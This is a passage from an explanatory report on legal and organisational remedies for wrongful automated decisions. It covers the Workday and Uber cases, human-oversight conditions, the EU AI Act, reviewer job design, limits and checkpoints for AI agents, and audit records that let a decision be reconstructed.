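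Even a clear victory would not have given OQ the power to get her loan, because SCHUFA can correct her data and recalculate her score, but only the bank can grant the loan.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether a software vendor can be liable under discrimination law. The main federal statutes on job discrimination apply to employers, a term they define to include an employer's "agent". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that word in July 2024 when she held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers hand over a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

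Workday argued that the statutes did not make agents separately liable. Judge Lin tested this with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies employers with a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. Relying on deployers alone fails most clearly in this case, because if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would answer for deliberate discrimination.

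She also limited when a software vendor counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not its agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had read his application. On this reasoning, a vendor whose software only applies a cut-off chosen by the employer would probably not be an agent.

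The judge dismissed the claims that treated Workday as an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The remaining claims rest on disparate impact. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using that theory, but applicants can still sue employers and their agents under it.

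#### The ruling of June 2026

Three other applicants had meanwhile joined Mobley and added claims under California's civil-rights law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that the California claims could proceed because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

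The judge also let one applicant pursue a disability claim. According to HR Dive, she has asthma and survived cancer, and she links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. But the judge dismissed another applicant's new race claim and struck a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the applicants did not have permission to add them.

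At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so none of this establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. The applicants still have to prove that the tools rejected protected groups at a higher rate and that the software caused the difference. That may be hard without Workday's own tests for bias. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege covers those tests. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law.

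The two sides also disagree about whether thousands of applicants can sue together. In September 2026 the applicants asked for class status, arguing that Workday used the same screening design across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday addressed the same point in November, when it asked the court to break up an existing group of claimants. *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports the company's argument that the applicants cannot show that the tools were used against them in the same way.

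The main practical advantage of suing a vendor is that one case can cover many deployers. If Mobley could not sue Workday, he would have to sue many employers separately, and each case would cover only some of his rejections. But Workday cannot give him any of those jobs, and the employers who could are not defendants.

Legislators could assign such duties directly, but Colorado's experience suggests this is difficult. Its 2024 AI law would have required employers, among others, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the state delayed the law, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026, before the original took effect.

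### When a decision is solely automated

SCHUFA settled what counts as a decision. European data protection regulators separately addressed when a human's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22(1), in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A company cannot escape the rule by having an employee routinely approve whatever the software produces.

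| What happens before the decision takes effect | Is it solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Software closes an account and nobody looks at the case | Yes |
| An employee approves every closure without examining it | Yes, under the regulators' guidelines |
| An employee with authority to refuse examines the evidence and then closes the account | No |
| A bank's employee refuses a loan, relying almost entirely on a vendor's score | The vendor's score can be, under SCHUFA |

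Nominal review therefore fails the test in principle, though an outsider may struggle to prove that a recorded approval was nominal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human involvement Uber had shown was little more than symbolic.

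Despite the ban, a company may automate a serious decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including human intervention. The original decision is still automated even if the person can complain afterwards.

### The Uber fine

A second dispute about Uber's account closures led to one of Europe's largest privacy fines. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took drivers' complaints to CNIL, the French data protection authority. The complaints eventually covered 171 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) notes that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024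 for sending data outside the EU.

The third decision concerned Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Its software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. It temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged, which prevented them from earning money through Uber. The Dutch authority found that the software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently.

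In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the ban on fully automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

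Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that people reviewed those cases, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

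The disagreement over permanent deactivations is factual, and records of who reviewed each case should help to resolve it. Uber's defence of the temporary deactivations seems to concern how serious they were more than whether a person was involved, but even a short suspension can matter to a driver who depends on each day's fares. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers lost income because the software suspected fraud.

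Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

### Responsibility without reversal

The Uber fine comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 drivers, but an administrative fine does not go to the people who complained or restore their accounts. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it is preparing a lawsuit for compensation. If that succeeds, some drivers will receive money for income they lost at least four years earlier. The fine is more useful to drivers who joined later, because Uber has changed its practices.

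Damages do not reverse a refusal either. A borrower who wins under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A court can also order the lender to act differently, but by then the house she wanted to buy may have been sold. Most US courts have held that individuals cannot obtain such orders under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a person with a wrong entry in her file may win money and still depend on the credit bureau's correction procedure to fix it.

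Contracts can further separate who pays for a wrongful refusal from who can reverse it. Suppose a court orders a bank to pay the woman $30,000, and the vendor whose formula caused the problem has promised to cover such losses. Bearing the cost gives the vendor a reason to improve the formula, but the woman's application remains refused unless somebody at the bank reopens it.

### Making managers personally liable

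A company can treat a fine as a business cost, so making individual managers liable too might help. US job discrimination law mostly doesn't hold them liable. As Judge Lin recounts in the Workday case, a federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable under two of the main statutes. The court reasoned that an employer who has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly correct that supervisor. That reasoning is less convincing when the fault lies in a vendor's software that nobody at the employer fully understands.

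The UK goes further in banking. Since 2016, banks have had to name a senior manager for each important area of their business, and regulators can fine managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. The UK rule resembles Thompson's proposal for named overseers, because everyone can see in advance who must answer for a known weakness.

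Whether such a rule leads to more reversals depends on which mistakes it punishes. In the earlier example, a loan officer gets credit G for a good override and blame B for a bad one, and B is 20 times G. Let C be a new penalty for confirming a wrongful refusal, and d the chance that anyone discovers the mistake. If p is again the probability that the refusal is wrong, the officer overrides it when

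p > B / (B + G + dC)

Without the penalty, p must exceed 95%. If C is 19 times G, the threshold drops to 50% when every mistake is discovered, but only to about 91% when 5% are. The 91% figure is more realistic because lenders seldom find out that a person they refused would have repaid. A penalty for approving bad payments or loans, which are much easier to detect, would raise the threshold instead. Personal liability could therefore make managers more cautious about reversing refusals.

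Holding a manager personally responsible also does not give them powers they lack. A named official at the Texas benefits agency would still have needed Deloitte to repair TIERS. If the official could neither order the repair nor pay for it, a personal fine would put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

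## Giving a reviewer the power to reverse a decision

Reviewers, like managers, can end up taking the blame for software they have no means to correct. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively, which they take to mean reducing the risks it creates. They name four conditions:

- causal power, the means to change what happens
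- epistemic access, enough knowledge to see what to do and when
- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, the wish to do the job properly

On their definition, someone who lacks any of the four is not an effective overseer.

### The four conditions in a fraud review

Suppose a vendor's fraud model stops the mortgage application of the woman who worked abroad. A reviewer on the lender's fraud team opens the case. His screen shows a score of 91 out of 100, the label "income inconsistency", and two buttons, "Confirm" and "Release". He has eight minutes for each case, and his bonus depends on keeping fraud losses low.

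The Release button clears the flag on an applicant's loan, so the reviewer seems to have causal power. But the vendor's model checks every loan again just before the lender pays out, and it will stop this one again for the same reason. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. The lender could find such faults by releasing a dummy application and checking whether the payment goes through.

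Whole committees can also lack the power to reverse a decision. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Ministers had that power and abandoned the algorithm's grades within days of a public outcry.

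The reviewer also lacks epistemic access. He needs to know what the model compared, but not the vendor's formula, because Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to do the job. If the model checked her stated income against a payroll database that covers only domestic employers, the inconsistency isn't evidence that she misstated her income. The screen doesn't show what the model compared, and her foreign payslips are in another system.

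The reviewer probably has self-control in the morning but may have lost it by the fiftieth case of the day. Sterz and colleagues say that exhaustion can undermine self-control, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

The bonus puts his good intentions under strain. A wrongful refusal never counts as a fraud loss, so he gains by confirming refusals whenever he is in doubt. He might resist the temptation, but the lender is relying on his character to offset its own pay scheme. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

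The reviewer therefore lacks both causal power and epistemic access, and training would supply neither. The vendor and the lender must provide the first by making a release last until the money arrives, and whoever designs the screen must provide the second by adding the payslips and the source of the comparison.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the result. This reviewer is therefore a poor target for blame, which is Elish's point about the moral crumple zone. People in his position may also feel that they are not to blame. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. A reviewer who feels detached from the outcome might also put less effort into the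 next case, although the experiment does not establish that.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, with no test of whether reviewers who meet them make better decisions. They also describe a person's position at one gate, so a reviewer who meets all four may still fail the reversal test.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these conditions a legal duty. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

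The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

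Sterz and colleagues show that these provisions cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. But the text contains almost nothing about fitting intentions, although large fines give companies some reason to care about them. Article 14 also requires that people be able to interpret the output, but it doesn't mention the input, which is the source of the reviewer's problem. Developers need only do what is "appropriate and proportionate", so courts and technical standards will have to define how much is enough.

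*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act requires developers to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias also depends on design and context. A warning from the developer would have done little to help the Polish job counsellors, whose interviews lasted about five minutes.

The power to reverse an output is also narrower than the power to reverse a decision. A developer could comply with Article 14 by letting a loan officer mark a low score as "disregarded", because the article does not require the lender's other approval checks or the loan's buyer to follow the loan officer.

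It also would not help the reviewer with the fraud flag. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that assesses creditworthiness but expressly leaves out AI that detects financial fraud. A fixed cut-off probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules people have written. Yet a fraud flag or a fixed cut-off can stop a loan as effectively as a machine-learning credit score.

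The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

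### Laws that require a clinician to review refusals

Some US states have a simpler rule for health insurance. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, bars an insurer from refusing care as medically unnecessary until its medical director has reviewed the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software. A similar California law, in effect since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians competent in the condition concerned to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

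These laws apply only to decisions that go against the patient, so software can still approve a request within minutes. This keeps the cost down. In the earlier example, the insurer refused 50 of 1,000 requests, and only those 50 would need a clinician's individual review.

The cost rises quickly if an insurer refuses many claims. At five minutes each, the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors reportedly refused in two months would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over that period. An insurer that had to pay for those hours might refuse fewer claims, which may be the law's most useful effect.

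But Arizona's law does not set a minimum time for each review or control how the insurer pays its medical director. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and these plans cover most Americans who get health coverage through an employer.

### Ways to design the reviewer's job

#### A decision that binds the other companies

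The lender could make the Release button work by changing its contract with the vendor. The contract would name a reviewer and a deputy to cover absences, and require the vendor to suppress a flag everywhere within four hours of either person's instruction. The company that buys the lender's mortgages could also agree to accept the reviewer's finding that an applicant's income is genuine, so that it could not later make the lender buy back the loan over that issue.

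The building industry in Great Britain has something similar. Since 1998, a party to most construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and both sides must follow the decision until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. A builder can therefore get paid while the argument continues. However, adjudicators are independent of both parties, so a vendor or loan buyer may be less willing to trust a reviewer who works for the lender.

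Someone also has to bear the loss when the reviewer is wrong. If the lender bears it, the vendor has little reason to object, but the reviewer fears blame again. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause. And a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it would not help with an intermediary bank that has no agreement with the lender, or with a legal requirement that no company can waive.

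#### Deadlines

An escalation deadline moves an unanswered case to someone more senior. For example, the reviewer might have one working day to answer, the head of fraud the next and an executive the day after. If 10 cases a day reach the head of fraud and each takes half an hour, they take five hours of that person's day. That is a lot of a senior manager's time, but it gives the manager a reason to find out why cases are late.

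Staff still need enough time to meet a deadline, though. The bank with the growing queue of alerts would eventually miss any deadline unless it hired people or reduced its alerts. Staff under pressure can also pause the deadline by asking the applicant for one more document. Allowing only one pause would limit this.

#### What happens when a deadline passes

Staff can ignore a deadline if nothing happens when it passes. The organisation therefore needs a default outcome, and its choice of default determines whom a delay harms.

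| Default | Result for the woman buying a house | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | She gets the loan | The lender bears any fraud loss, and fraudsters gain by flooding the queue |
| Refusal | She may lose the house, but has a decision to challenge | She pays for the lender's delay, and the lender has no reason to hurry |
| Temporary relief | The lender keeps its offer open, or pays the money into an account the seller cannot yet draw on | Extra administration, and some loss if the lender cannot recover the money |

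US rules on disputed electronic payments give customers temporary relief during longer investigations. A bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a customer's claim that a payment was wrong. In most cases it can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the customer's account in the meantime, so the bank goes without the money during the delay. If it finds no error, it can take the money back.

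Where temporary relief is impossible, the choice between approval and refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier queue, the bank held about 50 legitimate payments for each illicit one. Suppose that refusing a legitimate payment does $100 of harm and releasing an illicit one does $10,000. Refusing all 51 does $5,000 of harm and approving them does $10,000, so refusal is the better default. If the legitimate payments are house deposits and each refusal does $1,000 of harm, refusing all 51 does $50,000 of harm, and approval is the better default. This calculation ignores fraudsters who would change their behaviour once they learned of the rule. It also doesn't apply to genuine sanctions matches, which a bank isn't allowed to release however late its review is.

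#### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees "91 out of 100" first will tend to notice evidence that fits a high score. Sterz and colleagues discuss two ways to counter this. The system can make reviewers think about the case for some time before making a final decision, or it can withhold its output until they have reached their own view. Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept a system that forces them to think first.

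It also takes longer. If a full review takes 20 minutes instead of eight, a reviewer handles 24 cases a day instead of 60, and the lender needs two and a half times as many reviewers. Hiding the score achieves little if reviewers see only flagged applications, because they already know the software's result. The lender would have to mix in applications that the software passed, which adds more cases.

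#### Test cases and samples

Planted test cases can show whether reviewers catch known errors, and they take little time. For a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day, one daily test uses less than 2% of the working day. At that rate, a team of ten completes 50 tests in a working week, but each reviewer needs ten weeks to complete 50, so a manager can judge the team much sooner than its individual members. Airport security uses a similar scheme, in which software projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

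Test cases can also be useful for training. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see system errors in training get better at spotting them later. The main weakness of test cases is that somebody has to think of the errors in advance, so a lender that never thought about foreign earnings would not plant a test involving them.

Random sampling can find errors nobody expected, but it helps few people directly. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 500 of the refusals are wrong. A random sample of 200 refusals would contain about 10 of the wrong ones, and the other 490 people would hear nothing. To reach the rest, the lender has to find the cause those 10 errors share and reopen every case it affected.

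Software can also select which cases people review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. The EDPS similarly suggests that a benefits system pass cases with conflicting income records to a person. This directs staff time to doubtful cases, but nobody reviews errors in cases the software doesn't flag as doubtful. Also reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged cases would catch some of these errors.

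#### A second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer helps the applicant depends on the voting rule. Suppose each reviewer releases 60% of the legitimate applications that the software wrongly stopped, but also 5% of the fraudulent ones it correctly stopped. If the reviewers err independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule for releasing an application | Wrongful stops released | Frauds released |
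|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers can release | 84% | 9.8% |
| Both of two reviewers must agree | 36% | 0.3% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 65% | 0.7% |

Requiring two signatures is a common safeguard against fraud, but here it leaves almost two-thirds of the wrongly stopped applicants without a loan. A majority of three does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but takes three times as much reviewing. Real reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, especially if the second can see the first one's decision, so the true gains would be smaller.

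For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the AI Act forbids anyone to act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Requiring agreement makes sense there because it protects people from action based on a false match. The equivalent for a refused loan would be to require two people to confirm the refusal, so that either of them could release the application.

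### The case against letting one person reverse a decision

A reviewer who can single-handedly release any application is an obvious person to bribe. Banks therefore separate duties, having different employees propose, approve and pay out a transaction so that none can steal without help. Barings, a British merchant bank, failed to do this in its Singapore office, where Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the department that recorded and settled the trades. He hid losses that reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995.

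Favouritism is harder to detect because it may involve no dishonesty. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants in each of two ethnic groups with similar finances, and loan officers then override 80 refusals in one group and 30 in the other. Each override might have a sensible reason, such as a persuasive conversation, but the officers have still favoured one group. Lenders and US bank examiners both check overrides for signs of discrimination. Such overrides remain a legal risk after the removal of the effects test from Regulation B, since it is still illegal to treat similar applicants differently because of their ethnic origin.

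These objections are serious, and an automatic rule avoids both problems. But they apply to a reversal that nobody else sees, and a lender can let a reviewer reverse a decision alone without keeping the reversal secret.

Under one such arrangement, the reviewer can release an application immediately but has to record a reason, and another employee pays out the money. A third person, who does not report to the reviewer's manager, checks the releases every week. The lender also caps the total the reviewer can release between checks. With a cap of $2 million a week, a corrupt reviewer could put at most $2 million at risk before the next check. Releases above the cap would need a second signature.

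The weekly check could also deal with favouritism. If the checker finds that an officer accepted foreign payslips from one applicant, the lender can search for other applicants with the same evidence and offer them the same treatment. This is fairer than cancelling the first applicant's loan, and it lets the lender correct the rule as well as the single decision.

Requiring reasons only for overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. Poland's counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not confirming one, and Sterz and colleagues warn that staff who must file a report after an override may leave a wrong output in place. The lender could require a short reason for every decision, which would take half an hour a day for 60 decisions at 30 seconds each. The checker should sample confirmed refusals as well as releases, or the reviewer will learn that only releases are checked.

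Later checks work best where the bank can still undo the decision. A bank can close an account it reopened by mistake, but it may never recover a large payment to a fraudster. The case for requiring two signatures in advance is therefore strongest for large payments and weakest for reopening accounts.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these designs assume that adding a capable reviewer improves the system. Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen were described earlier, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which the evidence mostly does not support (Green, 2021). The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt software it would otherwise have struggled to defend, and both the agency and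 the vendor can blame the human operator when something goes wrong.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to misleading environmental claims. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, but combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI, as they might when they have information it lacks.

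Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main control on government algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

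Green's proposal might have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, because anyone defending income averaging in public would have been asked whether it was lawful. It would have done less for the woman in Texas whose benefits changed after an automatic update of the poverty figures, because reviewers cannot foresee every fault that will appear years after a system is adopted. She needed someone who could correct her record. The proposal also concerns government, and a private lender has no voters to approve its fraud model, though a regulator could demand similar evidence.

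Green makes a strong case against relying on a reviewer to make a bad system acceptable, but that case does not remove the need for reviewers in a system good enough to use. Sterz and colleagues also advise against giving up on human oversight before people have a clear idea of what makes it effective. Agencies could use planted errors and random samples to produce the evidence Green wants from them.

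### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts much of Green's argument but puts more weight on controlling the overseers. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Sztompka argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its institutions, such as elections, courts and limited terms of office, are designed on the assumption that officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux would likewise design human oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives.

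He distinguishes people who help to make a decision, such as a loan officer who considers a score, from people who correct or audit it afterwards. He then proposes six principles for both groups:

- **Justification.** The organisation must show that its overseers are competent, if possible through tests.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they don't become dependent on the company that pays them.
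- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, so that one person's bad motives matter less.
- **Limited powers.** No overseeing body controls everything, and others of similar skill can check it.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** People can challenge poor oversight through complaints, appeals or the courts.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Laux admits these principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates to a new client every few years has less time to learn how its systems work. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. Laux doubts the AI Act's two-person rule would improve accuracy much, because two people are too few to gain from combining their judgements. He says a third would be necessary. Testing also has limits. People easily agree that a system should not injure anyone, but they disagree about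 what a fair outcome is, so the results of testing whether overseers protect fairness may look more certain than they are.

A lender needs different controls for reviewers, who must have enough freedom to release an application, and for their checkers, who must have enough independence to question a release. But every added control takes time, and none of Laux's principles by itself gets the woman an answer before the seller's deadline.

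### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by planning and taking steps itself, such as reading files, sending messages or making payments. Suppose a lender's agents process 500 applications a day and take 200 steps for each. Approving all 100,000 steps by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 278 hours. The lender would need 35 full-time reviewers, who would probably soon be clicking "approve" out of habit.

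*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts the view that someone who must approve every output is a step in the process rather than an overseer. On this view, an overseer stands outside the process and can intervene to correct it. Overseers can watch in real time, review records later, or set limits on the system before it starts.

Reviewing records later takes less time but can be discouraging. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who checked students' conversations with an AI learning assistant for three months. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. A new filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on and made the work more interesting,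 but they were still unsure whether their feedback had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but a lender could avoid the same problem by telling its reviewers what happened to an applicant after the reviewers intervened.

Setting limits in advance avoids the need to approve every step. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that developers write a "behavioral envelope" that defines what an application's agents may do. Separate software enforces the limits by checking the agents' interactions with tools, data and each other, so safety does not depend on the agents limiting themselves. Developers can also add checkpoints where the application pauses until a person gives permission or supplies information. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype that demonstrates some of these mechanisms, but it is not yet evidence that the mechanisms would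 work at a bank.

The limits could cover spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues for controlling what an agent does at the moment it acts, and the control system it proposes includes a "budget and breaker" function. A lender might let an agent spend up to $200 at a time and $2,000 a day. Without the daily limit, an agent could split a large payment into small ones. The lender also needs a limit for all its agents together, since 50 agents with $2,000 each could spend $100,000 a day.

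But a spending limit does not protect applicants, because an agent could refuse 10,000 of them without spending anything. The lender therefore also needs limits on commitments, meaning actions that bind the lender or seriously affect someone else. These would include refusing an application, closing an account and adding someone to a shared fraud list.

A breaker could stop the agents when refusals rise suddenly. If the agents normally refuse 10% of the 500 daily applicants, they will refuse about 50 a day, and chance alone will rarely push that number above 70. A breaker that stops them at 75 would catch a fault that affects many people at once, but it would miss one that wrongly refuses ten returning emigrants a day, because the total would rise only to about 60.

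The lender may do better to place checkpoints according to how hard each action is to undo. An agent can quickly correct a wrong entry in the lender's own records, but it cannot undo rejections by other companies that have already seen a fraud marker. The lender could let its agents approve applications within set limits and request documents on their own, but have a person review each case before they refuse, close or report anything. Reviewing 50 refusals a day at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is slightly more than two full-time reviewers could cover.

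## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

A reviewer with the power to reverse a refusal may not hear about the case until months later. By then the credit bureau has updated the applicant's file, the vendor may have replaced its model, and the employee who handled the case has seen thousands of others. The reviewer has to rely on the audit trail, which records the data, rules, outputs and human actions behind the decision.

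### What the record has to contain

Suppose the woman who worked abroad complains in mid-September that a lender refused her a mortgage in March after a fraud alert. A minimal log might hold only the line "3 March 2026, 10:41, R. Hale, refused." A fuller record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case numbers | Lender M-20417; fraud vendor F-88153 |
| Data on 3 March | Stated income $74,000; debts 34% of income; credit score 644; foreign payslips received 1 March |
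| Versions | Fraud model 4.2; domestic payroll database of 28 February; lender's rules of 12 January |
| Identity check | Passed |
| Credit score | 644 against a cut-off of 640: passed |
| Fraud model | 91 against a limit of 80: stopped for "income inconsistency", no matching employer |
| What the reviewer saw | The fraud score and its label, but not the payslips |
| Time the file was open | 45 seconds |
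| Decision and reason | R. Hale confirmed the stop: "income not verified" |
| Effect | Refusal notice sent 4 March |

Unlike the one-line log, this record shows the September reviewer that the payslips arrived two days before the decision, that neither the model nor Hale used them, and that the model searched only domestic employers. The refusal was therefore probably wrongful, and the reviewer knows which gate to set aside. A search for refusals made for the same reason might also find other returning emigrants.

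The lender has to store the data as they stood on the day of the decision. If the reviewer reran the model in September, it would use September's credit file and might pass her without showing why she failed in March. The lender should also keep the original output, because the vendor may no longer run the old version, and some generative AI systems give different answers to the same input.

What the reviewer saw is probably the easiest item to forget. Without it, Hale would appear to have ignored payslips the lender had on file, and he could take the blame for a badly designed screen. The time he spent on the review is weaker evidence. Forty-five seconds is too short to check someone's income, but eight minutes would not prove that Hale had checked it, since he might have opened the file and then done something else.

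Even the fuller record does not explain why nobody sent the payslips to the vendor. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a framework that would cover such questions. They take their approach from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body reached a decision properly, not whether the decision was right. Their "reviewability" therefore extends over the whole life of a system, in four stages:

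- **Commissioning**: why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it identified and what it bought.
- **Model building**: how developers chose the data, then trained and tested the model.
- **Decision-making**: how staff and software handled each case, and what followed from it.
- **Investigation**: who audited the system, what they found and what they disclosed.

The sample record belongs almost entirely to the third stage. The payslips are probably missing because of something in the first stage, perhaps a specification that listed only domestic sources of income. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people responsible never thought to record such information. They also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from written procedure.

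Under the paper's framework, organisations would keep records that are accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever may demand an account. Recording everything can bury the useful information. A refused applicant might need one page, while a regulator might need statistics on 10,000 cases. The framework leaves the details to each organisation, and the paper does not test whether better records lead to more corrected decisions.

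### Why records break between organisations

The lender lists the woman's case as M-20417, the fraud vendor lists it as F-88153, and the credit bureau files its data by person. If the lender did not store the vendor's number, somebody has to match the records by name and time, which is unreliable when two applicants share a name or one application goes through the model several times.

Banks have largely solved this problem for cross-border payments. Since 2018, payments over the SWIFT messaging network have carried a unique reference that every bank on the route passes on unchanged. The woman's bank could use it to find out which intermediary had stopped her transfer, though not why. A lender could similarly give each application an identifier and require its vendors to store it with their results. Each application should get a new identifier, because companies could use a permanent one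 to link everything they hold about a person.

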